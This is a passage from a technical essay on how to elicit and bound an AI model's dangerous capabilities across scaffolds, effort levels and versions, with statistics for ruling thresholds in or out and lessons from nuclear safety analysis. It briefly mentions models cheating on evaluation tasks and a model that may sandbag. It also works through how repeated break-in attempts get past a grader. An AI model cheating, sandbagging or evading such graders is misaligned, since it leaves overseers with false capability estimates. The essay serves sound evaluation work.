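The range was too wide to settle what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, so METR also used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not believe it could fully automate AI research and development.

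A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Sun and colleagues did when they removed the reference fixes from SWE-Bench Pro. The evaluator should still record how often the model cheated, because its propensity to cheat is worth measuring. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate, so a rate measured in one scaffold may not hold in another.

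### Why the highest score may not describe real ability

The cautious scoring rule depends on the claim.

| Claim | Cautious score |
|---|---|
| An attacker who can retry will fail | Highest any-of-k score across settings |
| An operation that must succeed k times in a row will fail | Highest all-of-k score across settings |
| The model can do a task reliably | All-of-k score in the setting where people will use it |
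| A grader will catch every one of k attempts | Lowest all-of-k score across the settings in which it will run |

The last row can be much stricter than you would expect from an average. At low effort, the laboratory's grader flags 81 per cent of attempted break-ins. If it has an independent 81 per cent chance of flagging each attempt, someone who tries ten times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. But if it always flags 81 out of 100 kinds of break-in and never flags the other 19, someone who keeps repeating one kind chosen at random has only a 19 per cent chance.

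For rule-out claims, an evaluator could use the any-of-k score for everything, since in any one setting it is at least as high as the average and the all-of-k score. This would be safe but often far too pessimistic. In the example with settings A and B, the evaluator would assign a 99.9 per cent chance of success to an operation that has to succeed ten times in a row, even though the worst case for that operation is 50 per cent.

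The any-of-k score also keeps rising with k, even if the model has no skill. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options will get about 94 per cent of them right at least once in ten attempts. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. To check whether lucky guesses explained their own results, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in one set of mathematics questions. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, so luck was not the main explanation there. An evaluator can limit the effect of lucky guesses by choosing tasks that a guess is very unlikely to solve, and by setting k to the number of attempts the attacker could really make.

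## Testing for a single bounding setting, and what to report when there is none

An evaluator who knows which scaffolds, model versions, effort levels and scoring rules to consider still has to find out whether one setting gives the worst value of every metric. The test has six steps:

1. List the metrics with their thresholds, the controls, and every position of each control that the named attacker could use.
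2. Pick a starting setting and change one control at a time.
3. Change the controls in pairs, to see whether the effect of one depends on another.
4. For each metric, find the setting with the most hazardous value and any others close behind. A setting that is on the list for every metric is a candidate bounding setting.
5. Rerun the candidates on tasks that played no part in choosing them.
6. Report the bounding setting if one survives, and otherwise the envelope.

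For some controls, a single setting gives the best result on a given metric. *GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 47 browser games. The model met all the core requirements for 18 games with full access to tools, but for only 6 to 9 with limited access. Raising its turn limit from 30 to 120 raised the count from 7 to 18. For this metric, an evaluator could fix both controls at their maximum. The best effort setting was less clear, with 19 successes at high effort and 18 at maximum.

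The pilot should cover every position of a control, because the effect may change direction partway. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.6 at low effort, 20.5 at high and 25.4 at extra-high. A pilot that stopped at high would have suggested that more effort makes the model slightly worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at medium, while the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort.

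The same benchmark shows why pairs of settings matter. All 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models, and longer reasoning fills it sooner. Its score fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high effort. An evaluator who tested effort only with ample context could miss such a drop.

### Twelve settings and three metrics

The laboratory has two versions of its model, two scaffolds and three effort levels, which make 12 settings. It measures how many tasks the model solves, how many it solves for under five dollars, and in how many it gains a foothold. The 12 settings are few enough to run them all on the original 100 tasks.

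| Version | Scaffold | Effort | Solved | Solved for under $5 | Footholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Simple | Low | 31 | 24 | 42 |
| Standard | Simple | Medium | 40 | 25 | 51 |
| Standard | Simple | High | 46 | 13 | 57 |
| Standard | Elaborate | Low | 36 | 21 | 47 |
| Standard | Elaborate | Medium | 45 | 16 | 55 |
| Standard | Elaborate | High | 42 | 7 | 60 |
| Helpful-only | Simple | Low | 41 | **36** | 58 |
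| Helpful-only | Simple | Medium | 55 | 34 | 70 |
| Helpful-only | Simple | High | **68** | 19 | 80 |
| Helpful-only | Elaborate | Low | 50 | 30 | 66 |
| Helpful-only | Elaborate | Medium | 66 | 22 | 78 |
| Helpful-only | Elaborate | High | 60 | 9 | **86** |

The model version is the simplest setting to choose. With the scaffold and effort held fixed, the helpful-only version scores higher than the standard one on all three metrics in all six comparisons. The laboratory can probably leave the standard version out of later tests of these metrics.

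Scaffold and effort are harder, because they can interact. To measure the interaction, the laboratory starts from the helpful-only version with the simple scaffold at medium effort and calculates

I = h(both changes) − h(scaffold only) − h(effort only) + h(neither).

For tasks solved, I is 60 − 66 − 68 + 55 = −19, so the combination solves 19 fewer tasks than it would if the two separate gains added up. For footholds, I is 86 − 78 − 80 + 70 = −2, so the gains nearly add up. An interaction matters here only if it changes which setting scores highest. The interaction for tasks solved does, because the elaborate scaffold adds 11 tasks at medium effort but loses 8 at high effort.

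The laboratory decided beforehand that any setting within five tasks of the highest score on a metric would be a candidate for that metric. That gives two candidates for tasks solved (68 and 66), two for cheap solutions (36 and 34) and one for footholds (86). No setting is a candidate for all three metrics. The laboratory then runs the five candidates, all of which use the helpful-only version, on 100 new tasks of the same kinds.

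| Setting | Solved | Solved for under $5 | Footholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, low effort | 40 | 29 | 57 |
| Simple, medium effort | 54 | **35** | 69 |
| Simple, high effort | **67** | 18 | 79 |
| Elaborate, medium effort | 63 | 21 | 77 |
| Elaborate, high effort | 61 | 10 | **84** |

Medium effort now gives the highest number of cheap solutions, which suggests that low effort's small lead in the first round was luck. The other two worst cases occur in the same settings as before. Because the three worst cases occur in three different settings, the laboratory reports an envelope of 67, 35 and 84 and names the setting behind each value.

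It could also report one setting and its shortfalls. The simple scaffold at high effort falls short of the envelope by 0, 17 and 5 tasks. A reader who cares only about tasks solved and footholds might accept that setting as nearly bounding, but it misses about half the cheap solutions.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

An evaluator who picks the best of many settings picks partly for skill and partly for luck. Suppose that all 12 settings have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and that the evaluator tests each on 100 independent tasks. Each score then varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 12 independent scores lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so on average

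highest observed score ≈ 50 + 1.63 × 5 ≈ 58 per cent.

With 48 settings, the highest score is about 61 per cent. If the evaluator reruns the winning setting on new tasks with the same model, the score drops back to 50 per cent on average, because the extra points were due to chance.

The error is smaller when the settings share the same tasks and the model always solves some and never solves others, because the scores then differ less by chance. It is larger when each setting gets only a few long runs. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 analyse data from a simulated physics experiment, with three sessions at each of four effort levels. The three sessions at the default level scored between 8 and 89 per cent of an expert's analysis. The averages at medium, high and maximum effort were 36, 49 and 38 per cent, but three sessions per level were too few to tell them apart. With one session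 per level, almost any of these three could have come out as the worst case. Only low effort was clearly different, with no session above 11 per cent.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to choose settings on one set of tasks and report results on another. It calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests starting with 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, but adds that the absolute sizes usually matter more. This holds for a rule-out claim, because if the laboratory had kept back only 25 of its original 100 tasks and the model had solved 17 of them, the true rate could easily have been as high as 83 per cent.

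### Limits for ruling out and ruling in

Selection error inflates the highest score. This makes a rule-out claim more conservative but raises the risk of a false rule-in claim, so the two claims need different statistics.

A one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is a number, calculated from the results, that falls below the true success rate in at most 5 per cent of tests. For 68 successes in 100 tasks, it is about 76 per cent. Let U(s) be this limit for setting s, and M the highest true rate among the 12 settings. Some setting s* has that rate. The highest of the 12 limits is at least U(s*), so it can fall below M only if U(s*) does, and therefore

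P(highest U(s) < M) ≤ P(U(s*) < M) ≤ 5%.

The laboratory can use the highest ordinary limit as its upper bound, without correcting for the number of settings. It may rule out a threshold if all 12 limits are below that threshold.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved the general result for products that have to meet several standards. Upholstery fabric, for example, has to pass separate tests for strength, colourfastness, flammability and other properties. If a buyer tests each property with a 5 per cent risk of passing bad fabric, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, the risk of accepting bad fabric is also at most 5 per cent. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test. Berger shows that the risk is greatest when one property just fails its standard and all the others are very good. For the laboratory, this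 corresponds to one setting right at the danger threshold and 11 far below it.

The rule protects the public but makes it harder for a laboratory to clear a safe model. Suppose the model is safe in all 12 settings and has a 90 per cent chance of passing the test in each. If the results are independent, it passes all 12 tests only 28 per cent of the time. Adding settings lowers this chance further, and the remedy is to use more tasks.

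A rule-in claim needs only one setting to reach the threshold, so testing 12 settings gives 12 chances of a false claim. Suppose every setting's true score is just below the threshold. If the laboratory calculates a 95 per cent lower limit for each setting and makes the claim when any limit clears the threshold, it will be wrong up to 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). To keep the risk to 5 per cent, it can divide that risk among the settings by using a limit of about 99.6 per cent for each (the Bonferroni correction), or it can choose one setting in the first round and apply an ordinary 95 per cent limit to that setting's score on new tasks.

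| Metric | Threshold | Highest upper limit, first round | Best score on new tasks | Its lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 75 | 76 | 67 | 58 |
| Solved for under $5 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 27 |
| Footholds | 95 | 91 | 84 | 77 |

The laboratory can rule out 95 footholds. It narrowly fails to rule out 75 solved tasks, even though no setting scored above 68. For cheap solutions, it can neither rule out the threshold nor establish that the model reaches it. The lower limits in the table are not corrected for having rerun several candidates, and the correction would only reduce them. Since the cheap-solutions score of 35 is above the threshold of 30, a cautious laboratory would add the safeguards.

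Each rerun gives a dangerous setting another chance to pass by luck, and with two chances the risk rises from 5 to almost 10 per cent. The laboratory should therefore plan a larger test rather than rerun only the setting whose limit came out at 76 and keep the lower result. If it ran every setting on 300 new tasks and the highest score was again 68 per cent, the upper limit would be about 72 and the claim would succeed.

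The argument extends to several metrics if the claim is that all of them stay below their thresholds. That claim covers 36 results, and the risk of making it wrongly is still at most 5 per cent. The argument doesn't extend to publishing three upper limits and expecting all three to hold, because the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15 per cent.

These calculations treat the tasks as independent samples of the break-ins that matter. If 20 of the tasks are small variations on the same server, they provide less evidence than 20 independent tasks would, and the limits are too narrow. The limits also don't cover settings that the laboratory didn't run, so a rule-out claim still needs a safety margin.

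### The best setting and the union of solved tasks

The model solves at most 68 tasks under any single setting, but it solves different tasks under different settings. Suppose it solves 83 of the original 100 tasks under at least one setting in the grid. The threshold of 75 lies between 68 and 83, so the laboratory has to decide which number better reflects what its attacker could do.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. Let pᵢ(s) be the chance that the model solves task i under setting s.

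| Quantity | Chance of solving task i | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Best single setting | pᵢ(s), with the same s for every task | Find the setting with the best average |
| Best setting for each task | Highest pᵢ(s) over all s | Know in advance which setting suits the task |
| Union | 1 − (1 − pᵢ(s₁)) × … × (1 − pᵢ(s₁₂)) | Try all 12 settings and recognise a success |

Each quantity is at least as large as the one above it. If a task has a 50 per cent chance of success in every setting, the first two quantities are both 50 per cent, but the union is 99.98 per cent. A large union can therefore come from repeated attempts alone, even when no setting is stronger than the others.

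Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with two scaffolds. Each produced 18 successful games out of 47, but only ten games succeeded with both, so 26 succeeded with at least one. That equals the highest total for any single one of their nine combinations of model and scaffold. Each scaffold had only one run per game, though, so some of the difference may be chance, as with effort levels. An evaluator could find out how much by running each scaffold twice and comparing the overlap between runs of the same scaffold with the overlap between the two scaffolds.

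An attacker can achieve the union only if failed attempts cost little and go unnoticed by the defenders, and the attacker can tell when an attempt succeeds. In that case, the laboratory should list trying the settings in sequence as a separate setting, though few solutions might stay under five dollars if the attacker tries all 12 on each target. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the laboratory should use the best single setting, or the best setting for each task if the attacker can tell beforehand which will work.

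### Envelopes that no attacker could reach

An envelope combines values from different settings, so it may describe a system that nobody could run. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model solves 55 tasks for $1,170 at medium effort and 68 tasks for $1,950 at high effort. The envelope pairs 68 solved tasks with a cost of $1,170.

| Setting | Cost per target | Success rate | Break-ins for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
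| Medium effort | $11.70 | 55% | 4,700 |
| High effort | $19.50 | 68% | 3,500 |
| Envelope | $11.70 | 68% | 5,800 |

A criminal gang with $100,000 and plenty of targets could expect about 4,700 break-ins at most. The envelope gives 5,800, an overestimate of 24 per cent. The gang couldn't reach 5,800 by using different effort settings on different targets, because any mixture gives a total between those of the two real settings.

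Whether this excess matters depends on how the decision uses the numbers. The laboratory's rule is to add safeguards if the model solves at least 75 tasks or at least 30 for under five dollars. With an "or" rule, the envelope gives the same answer as checking every setting separately. Each value in the envelope comes from a real setting, so if the value crosses a threshold, that setting does too.

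If a rule requires two conditions to be met together, the envelope can trigger a response that no single setting justifies. Suppose the laboratory would restrict access if the model solved at least 65 tasks, at least 30 of them for under five dollars each. The envelope from the new tasks meets both conditions, with 67 tasks solved and 35 solved for under five dollars. But in the setting where the model solved 67 tasks, it solved only 18 that cheaply, and in the setting where it solved 35 that cheaply, it solved only 54 in total. Ratios and products of metrics, such as break-ins per dollar, have the same problem.

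The laboratory can fix this by treating the combined quantity as a metric. It calculates break-ins per $100,000 for each setting and takes the highest value, 4,700. For the "and" rule, it checks whether any single setting meets both conditions. Both steps can use existing runs, as long as the laboratory recorded each run's cost and outcome.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) allows a safety argument to rely on an idealisation that isn't literally true, provided somebody shows that it is true enough for the decision. The envelope meets this standard if all of it stays below every threshold. The evaluator needs to ask whether any system could reach the envelope only when it crosses a threshold and the separate settings might all stay below.

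When a laboratory compares a new model with an old one in use, an envelope that no single setting can produce can make the comparison less cautious. Comparing an envelope for the old model with a single setting of the new one favours the new model, just as uneven elicitation does. The laboratory should compare the two models setting by setting, or at least build both envelopes from the same list of settings.

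### What a grid costs

Adding a third scaffold, a fourth effort level and the option of internet access would give the laboratory a full grid of 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 settings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through a selection of benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at roughly $800 in fees. At that price, testing all 48 settings would cost about $38,000, close to the $40,000 that the leaderboard's creators spent on their original comparison of many models.

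| Design | Settings | Cost at $800 each | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 48 | $38,400 | Settings outside the grid |
| Starting setting, single changes and pairs | 25 | $20,000 | Effects that need three or more changes at once |
| Helpful-only version, all other combinations | 24 | $19,200 | Settings where the standard version is worse |
| Starting setting and single changes | 8 | $6,400 | Every interaction |

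Changing one control at a time would have meant testing only five of the 12 settings in the laboratory's grid. This would have found the worst case for tasks solved, but it would not have tested the elaborate scaffold at high effort, so the highest number of footholds recorded would have been 80 instead of 86.

The two designs in the middle require about the same amount of testing but rely on different assumptions. Testing pairs assumes that combining three controls has no effect that the pairs would not reveal. Dropping the standard version assumes that removing refusals never lowers a score, which the laboratory can check on a few pairs first. For metrics of ability, dropping the standard version is probably the better choice, because it keeps every combination of scaffold, effort and internet access. For over-refusal, dropping it would exclude the worst case.

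Assuming that every setting costs the same is also optimistic. In *HEP-Ex-Bench*, sessions at maximum effort cost $69 on average, compared with $34 at the default. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Ndzomga reports that one run of a state-of-the-art model on a single benchmark cost as much as $2,829. The $800 figure also covers little repetition, since most of these benchmarks record one attempt per task.

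Evaluators can save money by cutting tasks as well as settings. Ndzomga tested agents only on tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 per cent. By the study's estimate, this saves about $447 per agent, or roughly $21,000 across 48 settings. The shorter tests ranked agents well but predicted their scores less reliably. For agents whose scaffold was not used to choose the tasks, the best selection method on each benchmark ordered about 90 per cent of pairs correctly on average, but explained only 65 per cent of the variation in scores. Ndzomga advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability.

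A shortened test could therefore help to pick candidates for full testing, but this has risks. The study ranked different agents, whose scores may differ more than those of neighbouring settings of one model. It ranked them by success rate, and a task filter that preserves that order may not preserve the order for cost. The filter also drops the hardest tasks because they do little to separate the agents, but those tasks may be the ones that matter for a danger threshold. Finally, a rule-out claim needs an upper limit for every setting on the list, including those that the short test eliminated.

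### What to record and what to review

Reviewers can check very little of this from a final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final one. It also asks them to keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or the final test. It wrote this guidance for simpler automated tests, but says many of the practices also apply to agents.

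| Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Every setting tried, including abandoned ones | Whether the evaluator left out a high score |
| A dated plan with the metrics, thresholds and number of tasks | Whether any of these changed after the results came in |
| Which tasks helped to choose a setting and which scored it | Whether the reported score includes selection error |
| Cost, tokens and outcome of each run | Whether the worst values can occur together |
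| Full logs, model version, provider and code version | Whether another team could repeat the test, and whether bugs or refusals lowered the score |

The provider belongs in the record because the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers, for instance if one company allows a shorter context window.

A dated plan is hard to reconcile with elicitation, because nobody can list all the useful prompts before trying any. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol that allows for this. The evaluator registers the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the planning phase and runs pilots at the start of data collection. The evaluator can change the registered plan but has to explain the changes in the final report. The laboratory could register its metrics, thresholds, rule for choosing candidates and number of final tasks, and leave the prompts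 open. The paper illustrates the protocol with five existing studies and a hypothetical one, which shows that it fits many kinds of evaluation, but the evidence that registration reduces selective reporting comes from other sciences.

The AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist calls for a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis, a pilot study, and care to keep test data out of the tuning. The institute's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. Negative results are essential when reporting a grid of settings, because readers can't tell that a setting is the worst case without seeing the ones that scored lower.

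Records show what the evaluator did, but a rule-out claim also rests on things nobody measured. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. One such assumption is that elicitation was adequate. They think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by giving evaluators more access than the public has. They say it is unclear how anyone could justify it for harm that a model might cause by itself, because evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do.

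Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development where the assumptions are not well justified. Given their view of autonomous harm, that could stop much of the work on high-risk systems now, and many developers would reject it. A laboratory can still publish the list without agreeing to halt development. A reviewer can then test the weakest part of the claim instead of rechecking that 68 is less than 75.

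Not every assumption deserves the same attention. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers keep a register of what they don't fully understand, and ask of each item whether the decision depends on it. The same question works for a list of assumptions. For the laboratory's claim that an attacker using its model would solve fewer than 75 per cent of such tasks, a short version might look like this:

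| Assumption | Evidence | Does the claim depend on it? | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have no better scaffold than the two tested | A survey of public tools; no outside team has tried to beat the score | Yes | The limit of 76 is too low and needs a margin |
| Attackers use one setting per target | Assumed, because a failed attempt may raise the alarm | Yes | The relevant figure is nearer 83 than 68 |
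| The model did not sandbag | None yet; the laboratory has not fine-tuned it on these tasks | Yes | All the scores could be too low by an unknown amount |
| The tasks are independent and typical of real networks | Separate teams built them; no comparison with real break-ins | Yes | The limits are too narrow or describe the wrong targets |
| The helpful-only version is the more dangerous one | Higher on all three metrics in six comparisons | No, because the grid includes both versions | Nothing changes |
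| One attacker could reach all the worst values together | None; no tested setting does | No, because the claim concerns one metric | Nothing changes |

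## Where engineering analogies hold and where they fail

Nuclear engineers also have to choose cautious assumptions for several metrics at once. In *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns that one set of cautious inputs may not give cautious results for every criterion, and advises analysts to choose inputs separately for each kind of accident and each criterion. An evaluator without a bounding setting has to do much the same, so other methods from nuclear engineering may be useful too.

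### How nuclear engineers choose cautious assumptions

A deterministic safety analysis begins with a particular fault, such as a broken pipe. A computer program calculates how temperatures, pressures and other quantities change afterwards, and the analyst compares the results with acceptance criteria. These criteria set limits on, for example, the temperature of the metal around the fuel, the coolant pressure, or the radiation dose people receive. The IAEA recommends setting each limit well short of the point where a barrier would physically fail, with stricter limits for more frequent conditions.

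Analysts can also build caution into the program's physical model, the equipment they assume will work, and the conditions at the start of the accident. The IAEA describes four approaches.

| Approach | Physical model | Working equipment | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
| Combined | Realistic | Cautious | Cautious |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Cautious | Realistic, some unfavourable |
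| Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |

Nuclear engineers commonly used the fully conservative approach early on, when they knew too little to model accidents accurately. They rarely use it today, and the IAEA now suggests it only where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. Capability evaluation probably meets that condition, since nobody has a good theory of how a model's score depends on elicitation settings.

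Cautious assumptions can still hide important effects or cancel one another out. The laboratory's elaborate scaffold and high effort worked against each other when the metric was the number of solved tasks. The IAEA also warns that an assumption may stop being cautious partway through an accident. Similarly, the laboratory's combination was the worst case for footholds, which come early in a break-in, but not for solved tasks.

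### When low pressure and high pressure are both dangerous

The containment is the strong, sealed building around a reactor. If a large coolant pipe breaks, hot water escapes into the containment and turns to steam. An emergency system then pumps water into the reactor to cover the core again, and this water has to push out the steam inside the reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, higher pressure in the containment makes the core flood faster.

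The cautious assumption is therefore low containment pressure when checking whether the core will cool in time, but high pressure when checking whether the containment will hold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its reviewers in *Minimum Containment Pressure Analysis for Emergency Core Cooling System Performance Capability Studies* (1975) that the two analyses take their margins in opposite directions, and that engineers cannot use the low-pressure analysis to decide how strong the containment must be.

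To find the lowest pressure, analysts assume that every spray and fan cooler runs at full capacity with the coldest permitted water, that the containment has the largest possible free volume, and that its walls absorb heat quickly. To find the highest pressure, they assume that the plant has lost its outside power supply. The NRC also has them try a range of break sizes and locations and assume whichever single equipment failure raises the pressure most.

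The worst case for core cooling includes safety equipment that works perfectly. An analyst who always assumed broken equipment in order to be cautious would make the core look easier to cool than it is.

The NRC has revised the 1975 text three times, most recently in March 2007. Its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* still lists the minimum-pressure analysis as a separate section.

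### A roof that is heavy or light

A building can also be dangerous if it is either heavier or lighter than expected. Imagine a roof that weighs 100 kilonewtons (kN), or about ten tonnes, in a place where the wind can lift it with a force of 120 kN. To allow for errors in the weight, design rules have the engineer multiply it by 1.2 when a heavier roof would be more dangerous and by 0.9 when a lighter one would be.

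For the columns that hold the roof up, heavier is worse, so they have to carry 1.2 × 100 = 120 kN on a calm day. If the engineer keeps the heavy assumption when checking the wind, the net downward force is

1.2 × 100 − 120 = 0 kN,

and the roof just stays in place. With the light assumption, it is

0.9 × 100 − 120 = −30 kN,

so the roof needs anchors that can hold it down with a force of 30 kN. Even without any allowance for error, the force is 100 − 120 = −20 kN. The factor of 1.2, which was meant to be cautious, hid a problem that the engineer would have found by using the plain weight.

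The engineer designs the columns for 120 kN and the anchors for 30 kN. The column check assumes the roof weighs 120 kN and the anchor check assumes it weighs 90 kN. Both can't be true, but a building that passes both checks is safe at every weight in between because the net force changes steadily with the weight. An evaluator who tests a model only at the lowest and highest effort can't assume the same about the levels in between, because the model's score may rise and fall there.

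### How caution multiplies

Cautious inputs can also combine to give a result far more extreme than the analyst intended. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, gives an example in which radioactive material escapes into the air. The dose to a worker depends on the amount of material, the fraction that escapes, and how much of that fraction the filters and other barriers remove. If the analyst makes all three ten times worse than their best estimates, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

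We can use percentiles to measure how unlikely such a result is. Suppose three independent factors are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and those logarithms all have the same standard deviation, σ. On the logarithmic scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median. Setting all three factors to their 95th percentiles therefore puts the logarithm of their product 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above its median.

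The standard deviation of that logarithm is only √3 × σ, or 1.732σ, because a high value of one factor usually comes with more ordinary values of the others. The product is therefore

4.935σ / 1.732σ = 2.85

standard deviations above the middle, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The analyst wanted a result that would be too low 50 times in 1,000, but got one that would be too low about twice.

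The size of the overestimate depends on σ. In this table, the 95th percentile of each factor is ten times its median.

| Values used for the three factors | Product, as a multiple of the median | Percentile of the product |
|---|---|---|
| All at their 95th percentile | 1,000 | 99.8 |
| Two at their 95th percentile, one at its mean | 266 | 98.9 |
| One at its 95th percentile, two at their means | 71 | 96.1 |
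| True 95th percentile of the product | 54 | 95 |

The Safety Case Forum recommends setting about two inputs near their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. With these three factors, the combined result is still more cautious than its 95th percentile, but much closer to it than if all three were set high.

Too much caution about one hazard can create another. In one case from the Safety Case Forum, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils so that it could cope with the hottest contents. The liquid became too cold, so the operators shut down two of the coils. A later review found that a disused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid. If someone then reopened the coil, the liquid would flow out past the shielding and could expose workers to radiation.

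The same arithmetic applies if the laboratory estimates damage from misuse by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of targets each one tries, and the average damage per target. Setting all three high would exaggerate the total if they were independent. They may not be, since a cheaper model might attract more attackers and let each one try more targets. If the three factors always rose and fell together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the product.

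However, the arithmetic does not apply to choices that an attacker controls, because attackers don't pick their scaffold, effort level and prompt at random. An attacker who finds the most dangerous combination can use it every time. Assuming the worst available value of all three is therefore realistic, as long as the evaluator has tested that combination and found it to be the worst.

### Best estimates with stated uncertainty

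Engineers can avoid piling up cautious assumptions by calculating what will probably happen and how uncertain that result is. One version of this best-estimate-plus-uncertainty method has four steps:

1. Choose a realistic computer program and check it against experiments.
2. Identify the uncertain inputs that matter most, and use data to give each one a range and a probability distribution.
3. Draw a value for every input at random, run the program, and repeat many times.
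4. Check that enough of the results meet the acceptance criteria.

The IAEA describes the usual standard as 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the results comply. A simple way to meet it is to make 59 independent random runs and require them all to pass. If fewer than 95 per cent of possible results complied, the chance that n runs would all pass would be less than 0.95^n, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59.

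When there are several metrics, the analyst can count a run as a pass only if it meets all the criteria, because each run uses one consistent set of inputs and gives every output. Fifty-nine passes then support a claim about all the criteria together, and the analyst doesn't have to find a bounding setting.

The laboratory could use this method for its coding assistant by drawing jobs at random from its programmers' records and running each with the scaffold and effort that the programmer chose. But 59 clean jobs would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that at least 95 per cent of such jobs are clean, which is far too weak if the other 5 per cent might include a hidden backdoor. Showing that at least 99.9 per cent are clean, with the same confidence, would take 2,995 jobs without a failure.

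The method is less useful when the customer is malicious. If 59 randomly chosen settings all gave scores below a danger threshold, the laboratory could say that at least 95 per cent of settings do so. But the customer would then search the remaining 5 per cent for a setting that exceeds the threshold and could keep using it, so the laboratory cannot treat such settings as rare in the way that nuclear analysts can treat an unlucky combination of inputs.

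### What one writer on AI takes from engineering

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that AI safety research should adopt standards of evidence closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, and cites work from 2024 and 2025 that adapts engineers' safety cases to AI. In commercial aviation, designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose a similar number for AI because there are no long records of past failures, the ways of failing are not well defined, and the systems keep changing. Navaie instead proposes requiring stronger evidence for a claim when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

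Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe. Navaie compares the proposed standards to those for clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about a treatment easier to check. The proposed standards are meant to let outsiders audit a safety claim, not to certify the system.

Independent checking appears to be a weak point. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. The sample was small and one person classified the papers, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

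Whether an evaluator can borrow a particular engineering method depends on the conditions that make it work.

### Knowing which direction is dangerous

Engineers can often tell from physics whether a higher or lower value is more dangerous. Evaluators can usually tell this for the token budget when they measure the number of tasks solved, because a larger limit tends to let the model solve more, but they usually can't tell which reasoning effort or scaffold is the worst case.

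Engineers do not always know in advance which direction is conservative. The IAEA recommends sensitivity studies, in which analysts systematically vary the important inputs to find the most dangerous values. It notes that these values depend on the criterion, that an input's importance may change during an accident, and that changing one input at a time can mislead. An evaluator who runs a grid of settings is doing a sensitivity study for the same reasons.

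Engineering results generalize more widely than elicitation results. A heavier roof resists the wind better in every town, and the equation shows why. But the tutorial labyrinths in Rodionov's experiments hurt GPT-5.5 and sometimes helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a theory to explain the difference, an evaluator has to repeat the study for each new model, and perhaps for each kind of task.

A physical simulation usually gives the same answer each time an analyst runs it with the same inputs. Results from a capability evaluation can vary between runs, so an evaluator needs to run each setting several times, which makes the evaluation more expensive to repeat.

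### Listing and limiting the inputs

A nuclear plant has written operating limits on conditions such as power, temperature and pressure. The IAEA has analysts choose conservative starting conditions from within these limits. They don't have to consider a reactor that starts at twice its permitted power, because the operators must keep it within the limits.

A developer can set some limits of this kind. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can cap the reasoning effort, the tokens per task and the available tools, and the evaluator can test up to those caps. The caps no longer hold if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

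There is no comparable limit on what people can ask a model to do or how they can ask it. Navaie describes the possible inputs and outputs as effectively unbounded, so an evaluator can't calculate what share of all cases is dangerous. New elicitation methods make the problem worse. For example, an evaluator in early 2024 could not have listed training models to reason at length as one of the possible settings.

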